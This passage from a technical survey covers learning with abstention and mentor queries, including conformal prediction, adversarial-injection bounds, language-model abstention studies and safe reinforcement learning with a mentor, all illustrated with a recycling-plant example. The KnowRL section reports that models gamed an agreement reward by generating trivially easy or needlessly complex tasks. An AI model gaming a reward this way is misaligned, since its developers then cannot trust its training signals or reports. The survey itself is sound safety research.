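Suppose the plant combines each of the 16 thresholds with each of 16 abstention rules, making 256 experts. One rule never abstains, and each of the other 15 abstains at a different length. The expert that uses the 10 cm threshold and abstains at 3 cm makes no errors. If c is 0.1 and 40,000 of a million canisters are cartridges, this expert's total loss is 4,000. The learner's expected loss is at most about 3,350 higher, or 7,350.

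The guarantee bounds the total loss but not how it divides between errors and belt stops. A loss of 7,350 could be 73,500 stops or 7,350 burst canisters. If the designers consider a burst a thousand times as bad as a stop and set c to 0.001, the best expert's loss is only 40, but the learner's may be about 3,330 higher, and all of that excess could come from bursts. The average excess loss per round goes to zero as T grows, but the number of errors the guarantee permits keeps growing.

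### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Taylor and colleagues considered for AI safety, can give a coverage guarantee to any existing model, however bad. The common "split" version works as follows:

1. Define a score that measures how poorly a label fits the model's prediction for an input.
2. Calculate the score of the correct label for each of n calibration examples that the model did not train on.
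3. To miss the correct label at most a fraction α of the time, sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is no higher than this.

The proof holds for any model. It assumes that the new example and the calibration examples are exchangeable, instead of assuming realizability. The score of the new correct label is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance that it ranks beyond the cutoff is at most α.

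Suppose the model is the 10 cm threshold, and a label scores 0 if it matches the threshold's prediction and 1 if it doesn't. Among 999 calibration canisters, about 40 are cartridges and score 1. The other 959 or so score 0.

For 95% coverage, the cutoff is the 950th score, which is 0, so each set contains only the threshold's own label and the model never abstains. That label is wrong for every cartridge and right for everything else, so coverage is about 96% and the guarantee holds even though the model is wrong. For 99% coverage, the cutoff is the 990th score, which is 1, so every set contains both labels. This also meets the guarantee, but it amounts to abstaining on every canister.

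The designers could do better by choosing a separate cutoff for each length. All the calibration scores at 3 cm are 1, so the set for a 3 cm canister would contain both labels and the plant would call a worker. But the designers would have to choose how to group the canisters, and they would need enough calibration examples from each group.

Coverage can also overstate how reliable the definite answers are. A method that outputs both labels for 80% of inputs is never wrong on those inputs, so all the errors that 95% coverage permits can fall on the other 20%. One in four of the definite answers would then be wrong.

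The guarantee fails if the mix of inputs changes after calibration. For example, if a new supplier raises the share of cartridges from 4% to 50%, the method's actual coverage drops to 50%, although its nominal coverage is 95%.

Gibbs and Candès proposed an online variant in 2021 that adjusts the permitted error rate after each round. Let α be the error rate the designers want, αₜ the one the method uses in round t, and eₜ equal to 1 if the set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise. Then

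αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ (α − eₜ),

where γ is a small step size. An error lowers the permitted rate, which makes the later sets larger. The method outputs all labels if αₜ falls to 0 and none if it rises to 1, so αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T rounds shows that the number of errors is exactly

αT + (α₁ − α_(T+1)) / γ.

With α and α₁ at 0.05 and γ at 0.01, the method makes between 4 and 106 errors on a day's 2,000 canisters. Over a million canisters, its error rate is within 0.01 percentage points of 5%. These bounds hold for any sequence, even one that an adversary chooses, as long as the method receives every label.

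An average over rounds is a weak guarantee, however. A method that repeatedly outputs both labels for 19 rounds and no label on the 20th has a coverage of exactly 95% on every sequence, without looking at the canisters. The lower limit on errors is also odd for a safety device, because even if the model makes no mistakes, the method shrinks its sets until they miss the correct label about 5% of the time.

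### Abstaining on changed inputs

In 2020 Goldwasser, Adam Kalai and colleagues studied learning when the inputs change between training and use. Their learner has labeled examples from a distribution P and a batch of unlabeled test inputs, some or all of which an adversary may have chosen. It must make few errors on the test inputs it accepts and rarely reject an input from P. To do this, it can search for hypotheses that fit the training data about as well as its own classifier but often disagree with it on the test inputs, and reject the inputs on which such a hypothesis and the classifier disagree.

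The main result assumes the target is in a class with finite VC dimension. Goldwasser and colleagues also gave a weaker agnostic version, but some assumption about the test labels is unavoidable, because the training labels may give no information about inputs that occur only in the test batch. If every threshold that fits the training data classifies the 3 cm cartridges as safe, the learner finds no disagreement and accepts them.

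Klivans and colleagues later let the learner reject the whole test batch instead of individual inputs. Patel and colleagues showed in 2026 that the two models are equivalent if the learner must handle every distribution, according to *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026).

### Adversarial inputs one at a time

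*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) moved the problem to a stream of inputs. In each round, the learner sees either a clean input from a fixed distribution or one that an adversary has injected, without being told which. Mistakes count as errors on every input, but abstentions count only on clean ones. The correct label always comes from a target in the hypothesis class, so the problem is still realizable.

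Thresholds over a length that the camera measures with unlimited precision show what the learner gains. This class has no finite KWIK bound, but its VC dimension is 1. Suppose the learner knows the distribution of clean lengths and expects T = 1,000,000 rounds. It can keep track of the interval that must contain the true cutoff and act as follows:

1. If a canister's length is outside the interval, give the answer on which all remaining thresholds agree.
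2. If it is inside, the canister divides the interval in two. Predict the label that would leave the part with the higher probability of containing a clean length.
3. Once the whole interval has a probability of at most 1/T, abstain on every canister inside it.

Each mistake at least halves the probability of the interval, so there are at most 20 mistakes. After that, the expected number of clean canisters inside the interval is at most 1. The adversary can inject any number of lengths there, but the learner abstains on them without penalty.

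For general classes, Goel and colleagues track the probability that the remaining hypotheses can assign every combination of labels to k random clean inputs, starting with k = d and working down. With a known distribution, this leads to an error on the order of d² log T. Blanchard and colleagues combine all values of k into one weighted sum, which shrinks by a constant factor with each mistake. They prove a limit of

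d ln(1 + T) / ln(4/3)

mistakes and at most two expected abstentions on clean inputs. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the limit is 480 mistakes.

Knowing the clean distribution helps the learner a great deal. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that a learner without this knowledge can have an expected total of mistakes and clean abstentions on the order of √T over T rounds, even if the VC dimension is 1. In their construction, a million rounds are divided into 1,000 blocks. Each block draws on about 1,000 possible inputs, exactly one of which has a positive label. One block, chosen at random, is clean, and the adversary generates the others in the same way.

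While the positive input in a block is still unknown, the learner can predict "negative", which is wrong about once in 1,000 times, or abstain, which counts as an error only if the block is clean, also a 1 in 1,000 chance. Either choice adds about 1/1,000 of an error per round on average. What the learner finds out in one block doesn't help it in the next, so the total is on the order of 1,000 errors.

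Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee with an unknown distribution for every class of finite VC dimension, provided that the adversary fixes its injections in advance. Their learner keeps both mistakes and clean abstentions to about T^(3/4) over T rounds. Blanchard and colleagues improved this to about T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) clean abstentions, for any 0 ≤ α < 1, and proved that no learner can do better in general, apart from constant factors. With a million rounds, d = 1 and α = 1/3, the bounds are on the order of 100 mistakes and 10,000 clean abstentions.

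At α = 0, the limit on abstentions allows the learner to abstain in every round. So even with a correct hypothesis class, a learner that makes few mistakes may have to abstain on a constant share of clean inputs. The algorithms are also impractical for complex classes, because computing the weighted sum typically takes time exponential in d.

Blanchard and colleagues illustrate the model with a processor that predicts which way a program will branch and starts work on that branch early. A wrong prediction wastes some computation, so a hundred mistakes are tolerable. Goel and colleagues mention medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, where a hundred mistakes would be much harder to accept.

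### Noise in place of a wrong class

Heinzler's master's thesis extends the injection model to a setting it calls agnostic. Its guarantee covers thresholds when labels are flipped at random with a fixed probability below 1/2. The learner collects a batch of labels and removes the thresholds that make many more errors than the best one.

The thesis makes the injection model robust to unreliable labels, but not to a class without the true concept. It presents this setting as a better reflection of real data, which may involve noise or a misspecified model, but in the case it analyses, the true threshold is still in the class. With 10% noise, about nine out of ten 3 cm canisters would have the label that the true threshold assigns. If those canisters are gas cartridges, all of them have the opposite label, and no noise rate below 1/2 describes that.

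The other results for injected inputs have the same limitation. Their proofs require a rule in the hypothesis class that labels every input correctly, including the injected ones, so they no longer apply if an injected cartridge's label contradicts every remaining threshold.

### Language models that say "I don't know"

A language model can also abstain, but its developers have no list of hypotheses to compare. They usually train the model to abstain and then measure how well it does.

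In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to classify tasks by whether they can do them. Each model generates tasks meant to be feasible or infeasible for itself, then labels each task eight times. The reward is the share of labels that agree with the majority. If six labels are "feasible" and two are "infeasible", the reward is 0.75. Reinforcement learning then makes outputs with higher rewards more likely.

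Kale and Dhami measured progress in two ways. First, they had a model generate tasks of each kind and then judge them again, and scored how often the two judgments matched. Second, they tested the model on 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware data set. They scored this test by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's flags that were correct) with recall (the share of the questions it should have flagged that it did).

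| Model | Consistency before | Consistency after 30 rounds | SelfAware F1 before | SelfAware F1 after 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6% | 43.0% | 56.1% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 48.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |

The abstract of *KnowRL* reports accuracy gains of up to 28%, a relative figure for Llama, whose consistency rose by at most 9.6 percentage points. Even after training, both models contradicted their earlier judgments more than half the time. If unanswerable questions are the ones to flag, flagging all 1,000 questions gives an F1 of 66.7%, which is higher than Llama's score after training.

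The reward measures agreement rather than correctness, so a model that confidently calls every task feasible would receive the full reward each time. Kale and Dhami noticed that the models had begun inventing very easy or needlessly complex tasks that produced high agreement, and they added filters to remove some of these. The improvement on SelfAware suggests that the training taught the models something about answerable questions, but the reward doesn't guarantee this.

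AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, covers more kinds of questions. It combines 20 data sets of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively, for example because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. The team tested 20 models and found that extra training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, though newer models may do better.

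Adam Kalai and three co-authors offered an explanation in the same year, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 30% sure, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so training for high scores favours guessing. They propose announcing a confidence target t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and the same guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. Abstaining is then the better choice below 75% confidence, much as with the penalty c in online learning. The scheme works only as well as the model can estimate its chance of being right.

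### Why a measured abstention rate is not a KWIK guarantee

A benchmark that reports how often a model abstains also has to report how often its answers are wrong, because the abstention rate doesn't show whether the model abstains on the questions it would get wrong. Suppose two models would each get 20% of questions wrong if they had to answer all of them, and both abstain on 20%. One abstains on exactly the questions it would get wrong, so it makes no errors. The other abstains at random and is still wrong on 20% of the questions it answers.

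Khani and colleagues' system made no errors in testing, but such a result doesn't rule out a small error rate, and it is informative only if users ask the same kinds of questions as those in the benchmark. By contrast, a KWIK guarantee covers every order of inputs, including one designed to cause an error.

There is no limit on how many times a deployed language model can abstain. A KWIK bound depends on the learner receiving the correct answer after each ⊥, but a deployed model usually receives none, and its weights stay the same until the next round of training. If it abstains on 20% of questions today, it will abstain on about 20% of similar questions tomorrow.

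## Learners that ask a mentor, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, several researchers have studied learners that can ask a mentor, either a person or a program, for help. These learners take actions in the world, some of which are irreversible. Unlike a deployed language model, they always get an answer when they ask. The mentor either chooses the action or shows which one it would take.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) uses a two-state example to show why a learner needs a mentor. In the first state, action a earns a reward of 1 and leaves the state unchanged, while action b leads to the second state, a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In another possible world, a and b are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out by itself without risking the trap. Earlier theory usually assumed that there were no traps, or that the agent restarted after each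 episode.

The request for help takes the place of ⊥, and Kosoy uses the same symbol for it. But the mentor answers only with an action and doesn't describe what the other actions would have done. The learner has to infer that an action is dangerous because the mentor avoids it, so its guarantee depends on assumptions about the mentor.

### Delegating to an advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy's learner starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each of which combines a model of the world with a model of the mentor, whom she calls the advisor. The world has finitely many states and actions. In every hypothesis, the advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and in each state takes some long-run optimal action with probability above ε. The learner then works as follows:

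1. It picks a hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities, and follows that hypothesis's best policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action according to every remaining hypothesis. If so, the learner takes it. Otherwise the advisor acts.
3. It updates the probabilities after each step and discards any hypothesis that has become too improbable.

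In the two-world example, the learner might pick the world in which a is safe. The advisor would never take a in the other world, so the learner delegates. The advisor takes a, which rules out the other world, and the learner needs no more help.

With a discount factor of γ, the learner plans roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Kosoy proved that its average loss compared with the best policy is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and that it delegates on the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4) times. For a horizon of 100 million steps, these terms are 0.01 and 100. But both bounds contain a factor of N^(3/2), which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. This raises the bound on the loss to 10, above the maximum possible loss of 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take a horizon of about 10^16 steps, even without the remaining factors.

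The learner can eventually do better than an advisor who is safe but mediocre, provided the true combination of world and advisor is on the list of hypotheses. Suppose every hypothesis allows the advisor to take action c in some state, but c actually leads into a trap and the real advisor never takes it. The check in step 2 finds no disagreement, so the learner takes c without asking. It loses all future reward through this single error, whereas the bar owner's wrong rule caused the same small error every night.

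### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replaced the finite list with two countable classes, one that must contain the true world and one that must contain the mentor's policy. The classes can be very large. The first, for example, could contain all world-models that some program can compute within a time limit.

Their agent ranks the world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value among them. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks the mentor when the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or when its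 worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking goes to zero. They give no rate for either result, so the theorem does not bound the number of queries in the first million steps.

They also proved a safety result about events that have never happened before. For any event E simple enough for the class to describe, the class contains a "twin" of the true model that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Before E happens, no observation can distinguish the two, so the twin's probability stays at a fixed ratio to the true model's. While the agent considers the twin, any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another action or asks the mentor.

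The probability that the agent ever causes the first occurrence of E by itself is at most (1 − β)/w_E, where w_E is the twin's prior probability. If w_E is one in a million, limiting this probability to 1% requires β = 0.99999999. The designers don't need to know which event to worry about, but the agent avoids harmless new events just as strongly. The protection against E ends if the mentor ever causes it.

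Their proof assumes that the class contains the true world. For a finite class, a short original argument shows that this part of the guarantee can hold without that assumption. Suppose the class contains N world-models and a twin of each for the event E, all equally probable at first, and at least one of them gives the observed history a positive probability. Until E happens, each twin is as probable as its original, so some twin always has a probability of at least 1/(2N). If 1 − β is at most 1/(2N), the agent always considers that twin and never causes E by itself, even if all N models are wrong. For 1,000 models, β = 0.9995 is enough.

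The agent may still perform badly or ask forever, because the guarantees against both require the true world to be in the class. The designers also have to include twins for the right event, which at the recycling plant might be "crushing a 3 cm canister". Designers who have never heard of gas cartridges could include twins for all 15 lengths, but then the agent wouldn't crush a canister of any length until a worker had crushed one of that length. This is close to memorization, which also needed no correct hypothesis. In an infinite class, the probability can keep moving to other models, so no twin is sure to stay in consideration.

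### A query rule with numbers

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) makes no assumption about the class of possible worlds. Its learner sees no rewards and only tries to imitate the mentor. The mentor's policy may be stochastic and depend on the whole history, but it must belong to a known countable class.

The learner ranks its models of the mentor by posterior weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The learner then takes each action with a probability equal to the lowest that any kept model assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the learner asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

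Suppose the plant's software now moves the canisters itself and has three models of how a worker would handle an unmarked 8 cm canister:

| Model of the worker | Weight | Crush | Vent | Set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With α = 0.2, the learner keeps A and B but not C, whose weight of 0.1 is below 0.2 × 1. The minimums are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8, so the learner asks with probability 0.2. If the worker then vents the canister, the weights become 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, and the learner keeps C as well. For the next such canister, the minimum for crushing is zero, so the learner won't crush it unaided and asks with probability 0.7.

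Suppose a 3 cm gas cartridge arrives. A worker would always vent it, but all three models give crushing a probability of 0.97, venting 0.02 and setting aside 0.01. The minimums add up to 1, so the learner never asks. It crushes about 78 of the 80 cartridges that arrive each day. Its beliefs don't change, because it updates them only on actions the mentor chose. A smaller α makes the learner keep more models, but that doesn't help if they all give the same probabilities.

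When the class does contain the mentor's policy, let w be the prior weight of that policy. It always stays among the kept models with probability at least 1 − α/w. The asking probabilities, each cubed and added up over all time, have an expected total of at most

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12)/α³.

The learner may ask infinitely often, but its questions become increasingly rare. The weight w plays a role similar to the "grain of truth" in the 2016 proposal for a joint distribution. Since α must be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. If the mentor's policy is a 100-bit program in a class of all programs, 1/w⁴ is around 10^120.

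Cohen and colleagues also simulated a travel agency in which the mentor recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. The learner has 3^12 = 531,441 models of the mentor's choices. Each run lasted 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. Over 20 runs, the learner asked the mentor an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. With this example's values (17 actions and α = 10^(−14)), the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10^50. The method therefore seems to perform far better in practice than the theorem guarantees, at least when the class contains the true model.

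A further theorem states that events which are very unlikely when the mentor acts remain unlikely when the learner does. It applies however bad the event is, which makes it attractive for guarding against catastrophes. But the bound on the learner's probability falls extremely slowly as the mentor's probability falls. With the travel agency's values, an event over 1,000 steps would need a probability below about e^(−6 × 10^18) under the mentor before the theorem ruled anything out.

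Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly, and that realizability is often infeasible. They think it plausible that a close approximation would be enough, but do not prove it.

### A noisy expert

An expert's answers may also vary because the expert is unsure. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) assumes that an unknown function f* determines the probability of each answer and belongs to a known class F. Inputs may come in any order. The learner needs to find only the most likely answer, whereas a KWIK learner would have to estimate the probabilities.

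With two actions, f* can assign each input a number between −1 and 1. Its sign gives the better action, and its size, called the margin, is the difference between the two probabilities. The learner estimates this number, then calculates the largest gap between its estimate and the value given by any function in F that fits the earlier answers reasonably well. If the estimate is 0.3 and the largest gap is 0.2, all these functions have the same sign, so the learner doesn't ask. If the largest gap is 0.4, some may favour the other action, so the learner asks.

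If the margin is always above ε, the learner makes on the order of R/ε more errors than the best policy and on the order of R × E/ε² queries. R measures how hard it is to predict the expert's answers when all of them are visible. E is the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which functions that nearly agree on the earlier inputs can still differ widely on each new one. For linear functions of 10 features over a million rounds, R is about 138 and E is about 10. With ε = 0.2, this gives about 700 excess errors and 35,000 queries, ignoring constant factors.

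Sekhari and colleagues extended the method to agents that act over many episodes. They showed that if the expert is noisy and the agent can't ask questions, the number of recorded demonstrations it needs may grow exponentially with the length of an episode. An agent that can ask questions needs large margins only in states that the expert's best policy would visit. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, their method performed as well as learners that always asked, with far fewer queries.

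The agent restarts after each episode, so it loses at most one episode to a crash. If the true function f* is not in the class F, all the functions in F that fit the earlier answers may have the same wrong sign, and then the learner doesn't ask the mentor.

### Asking about unfamiliar inputs

The previous rules all depend on comparing hypotheses, but a learner can also ask when an input is far from those it has asked about before. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) combines this rule with an ordinary online learner. In its model, each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of all payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run.

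They assume "local generalization", which means that if the mentor's action for one input is used on another, its payoff differs from the payoff of the mentor's action for that second input by at most L times the distance between the inputs. They prove that even under this assumption, for any algorithm whose rate of querying the mentor goes to zero, there are problems on which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

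The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many short sections, each with its own safe action. Suppose L is 1 and there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 queries. At least 9,000 sections then contain no query, so the learner has to guess there and is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving all of them is about e^(−11.25), or roughly one in 80,000.

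The positive result therefore also requires the mentor's policy to lie in a known class of limited complexity. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if no small region of inputs is too likely to come up. The algorithm keeps weights on the policies in this class and does the following in each round:

1. It picks an action according to the weighted policies.
2. It looks for an earlier query in which the mentor took the same action on an input within a distance r. If there is none, it asks and follows the mentor.
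3. Otherwise it takes its own action. At random times it also queries the mentor to update the weights, much like the random audits of a KWIK learner.

The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the damage from each to L × r. With n measurements per input and T rounds, the total added risk of catastrophe is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic and other factors.

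In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent can also earn a high reward in a world with irreversible actions, which Plaut and colleagues had left open. They compare the agent's rewards with those of a mentor who starts in the same state and acts separately, so an agent that falls into a trap keeps losing reward relative to the mentor. Local generalization now applies to the probabilities of the next states. A mistake may affect all later rewards, so the total loss over T rounds can be about T times the added risk. But this risk shrinks as T grows, so the average loss per round goes to zero.

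For a million rounds, the new bounds give the following, again without logarithms and other factors:

| Measurements per input | Distance threshold r | Average loss per round | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 534,000 |

The logarithm alone is about 14, which would raise even the first loss to roughly 0.44. With 10 measurements, it takes about 10^22 rounds for the share of rounds with a query to drop to a tenth. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely useful in high dimensions and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

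If the policy class is wrong but local generalization holds, the guarantee weakens gradually. With one measurement, L = 1 and r = 0.001, ten mistakes on familiar inputs add at most 0.01 to the risk. A thousand mistakes could add 1, which would make the bound useless. An agent that relied on distance alone, with no limit on its mistakes, would need r to be so small that it would ask the mentor almost every time.

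The smoothness assumption fails when a small difference in the input matters a lot. Suppose the mentor crushes a harmless 2.99 cm tin but would vent a 3 cm cartridge, which is certain to burst if crushed. The payoff changes by 1 over 0.01 cm, so L must be at least 100 per centimetre. If a tin and a cartridge have the same length, no value of L is large enough.

Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the cancer risk rises abruptly once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They argue that a better description of the images would place a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot far apart. The agent needs only the distances, not the description. But they compare computing these distances perfectly to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is still a major open problem. Designers who don't know about cartridges would need a distance measure that separates cartridges from tins, and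 finding one isn't obviously easier than including the right hypothesis.

Some such assumption is necessary, however. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that no algorithm can do this in general with few queries, even with a finite VC dimension and well-spread inputs.

### Is a mentor easier to model than the world?

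The results differ in what they assume about the world and about the mentor:

| Work | Assumption about the world | Assumption about the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | One of N models, each paired with an advisor | The paired advisor avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally |
| Cohen and Hutter | In a countable class | In a countable class |
| Cohen and colleagues | No class | In a countable class |
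| Sekhari and colleagues | No class, but episodes restart | Answer probabilities in a class F |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024, and Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Local generalization | Policy in a class of finite dimension |

One advantage of making an assumption about the mentor is that the designers can choose the mentor, but not which canisters burst. They could have the workers follow a written procedure, or use an existing program they trust, and the mentor's policy would then be in the class by construction. A model of the mentor can also leave out why an action is dangerous.

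However, if a worker can always tell from the length what to do, the worker's policy contains the same information as the target. A class of thresholds then excludes the policy "vent at 3 cm and from 10 cm up" for the same reason it excludes the true concept. Assuming that the class contains the mentor's policy, instead of the true concept, helps only if the mentor's behaviour is simpler than the facts the mentor responds to, or if the designers can make it simpler.

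A mentor may also use information that the learner lacks. Suppose a worker vents exactly the 4% of canisters that hiss, but the software has no microphone. In the data, the worker seems to vent 4% of canisters at random. A learner that copies this frequency perfectly will vent 4% at random and crush about 77 of the 80 hissing canisters each day. The imitation theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the mentor's choice depends only on a history that the learner also sees.

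A mentor's behaviour can change over time. Cohen and colleagues allow a policy to depend on the whole history, so their class can include a worker who gets tired or learns from experience, but each policy in a broader class usually gets less weight. The two papers by Plaut and colleagues assume a fixed policy that depends only on the current input. Assumptions about a mentor seem easier to defend when the mentor does a narrow job with a written procedure than when the mentor is an expert who uses broad judgement.

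### Hypotheses that leave questions open

In 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing a theory called infra-Bayesianism, which addresses misspecification. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over what will happen, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions that leaves open which one is correct and whether the same one applies every time. The agent judges a policy by its worst expected result over the set. For any hypothesis in the class that contains the truth, the agent's regret is measured against the best worst-case expected result that a policy can achieve under that hypothesis.

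Suppose the plant earns 1 for crushing a safe canister, 0 for a burst, and 0.6 for setting any canister aside. The class contains nine hypotheses, one for each k from 1 to 9. Under hypothesis k, canisters of 10 cm or more are dangerous, each canister of exactly k cm could be either safe or dangerous, and all others are safe. The hypothesis for k = 3 contains the truth, even though it includes nothing about cartridges and leaves open how many 3 cm canisters will burst.

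The best worst-case policy for k = 3 is to set aside canisters that are 3 cm or at least 10 cm, and crush the rest. If 4% of canisters are 3 cm and 41% are at least 10 cm, this policy earns 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.82 per canister. A learner whose average regret goes to zero would earn at least about 0.82 per canister in the long run.

At least one set in the class must still contain the truth. If cartridges of both 3 cm and 5 cm arrive, none of the nine sets contains it. The designers could add a set that allows any outcome for any canister. The class would then never be misspecified, but in cases that only this set covers, the guarantee is 0.6 per canister, which the plant could get by setting every canister aside. The designers therefore still have to decide what to assume, but they no longer have to describe the rest of the world correctly.

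In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy applied this approach to bandit problems in which each action has an unknown set of possible outcome distributions. The mapping from actions to sets must belong to a known class. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extended the theory to more decision problems, including reinforcement learning. In both papers, an adversary may choose a new distribution from the permitted set in each round. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compared infra-Bayesian agents with classical ones, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examined how much computation robust bandit learning requires.

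These regret bounds don't remove the need for a mentor. At the plant, a learner that doesn't know k may have to crush some canisters to learn it, and its average regret can go to zero even if several burst. That is acceptable if a burst costs one round's earnings, but not if it destroys the plant. Kosoy's two-state example applies here too, because the learner can know that its class contains the truth and still have no safe way to find out which hypothesis is right.
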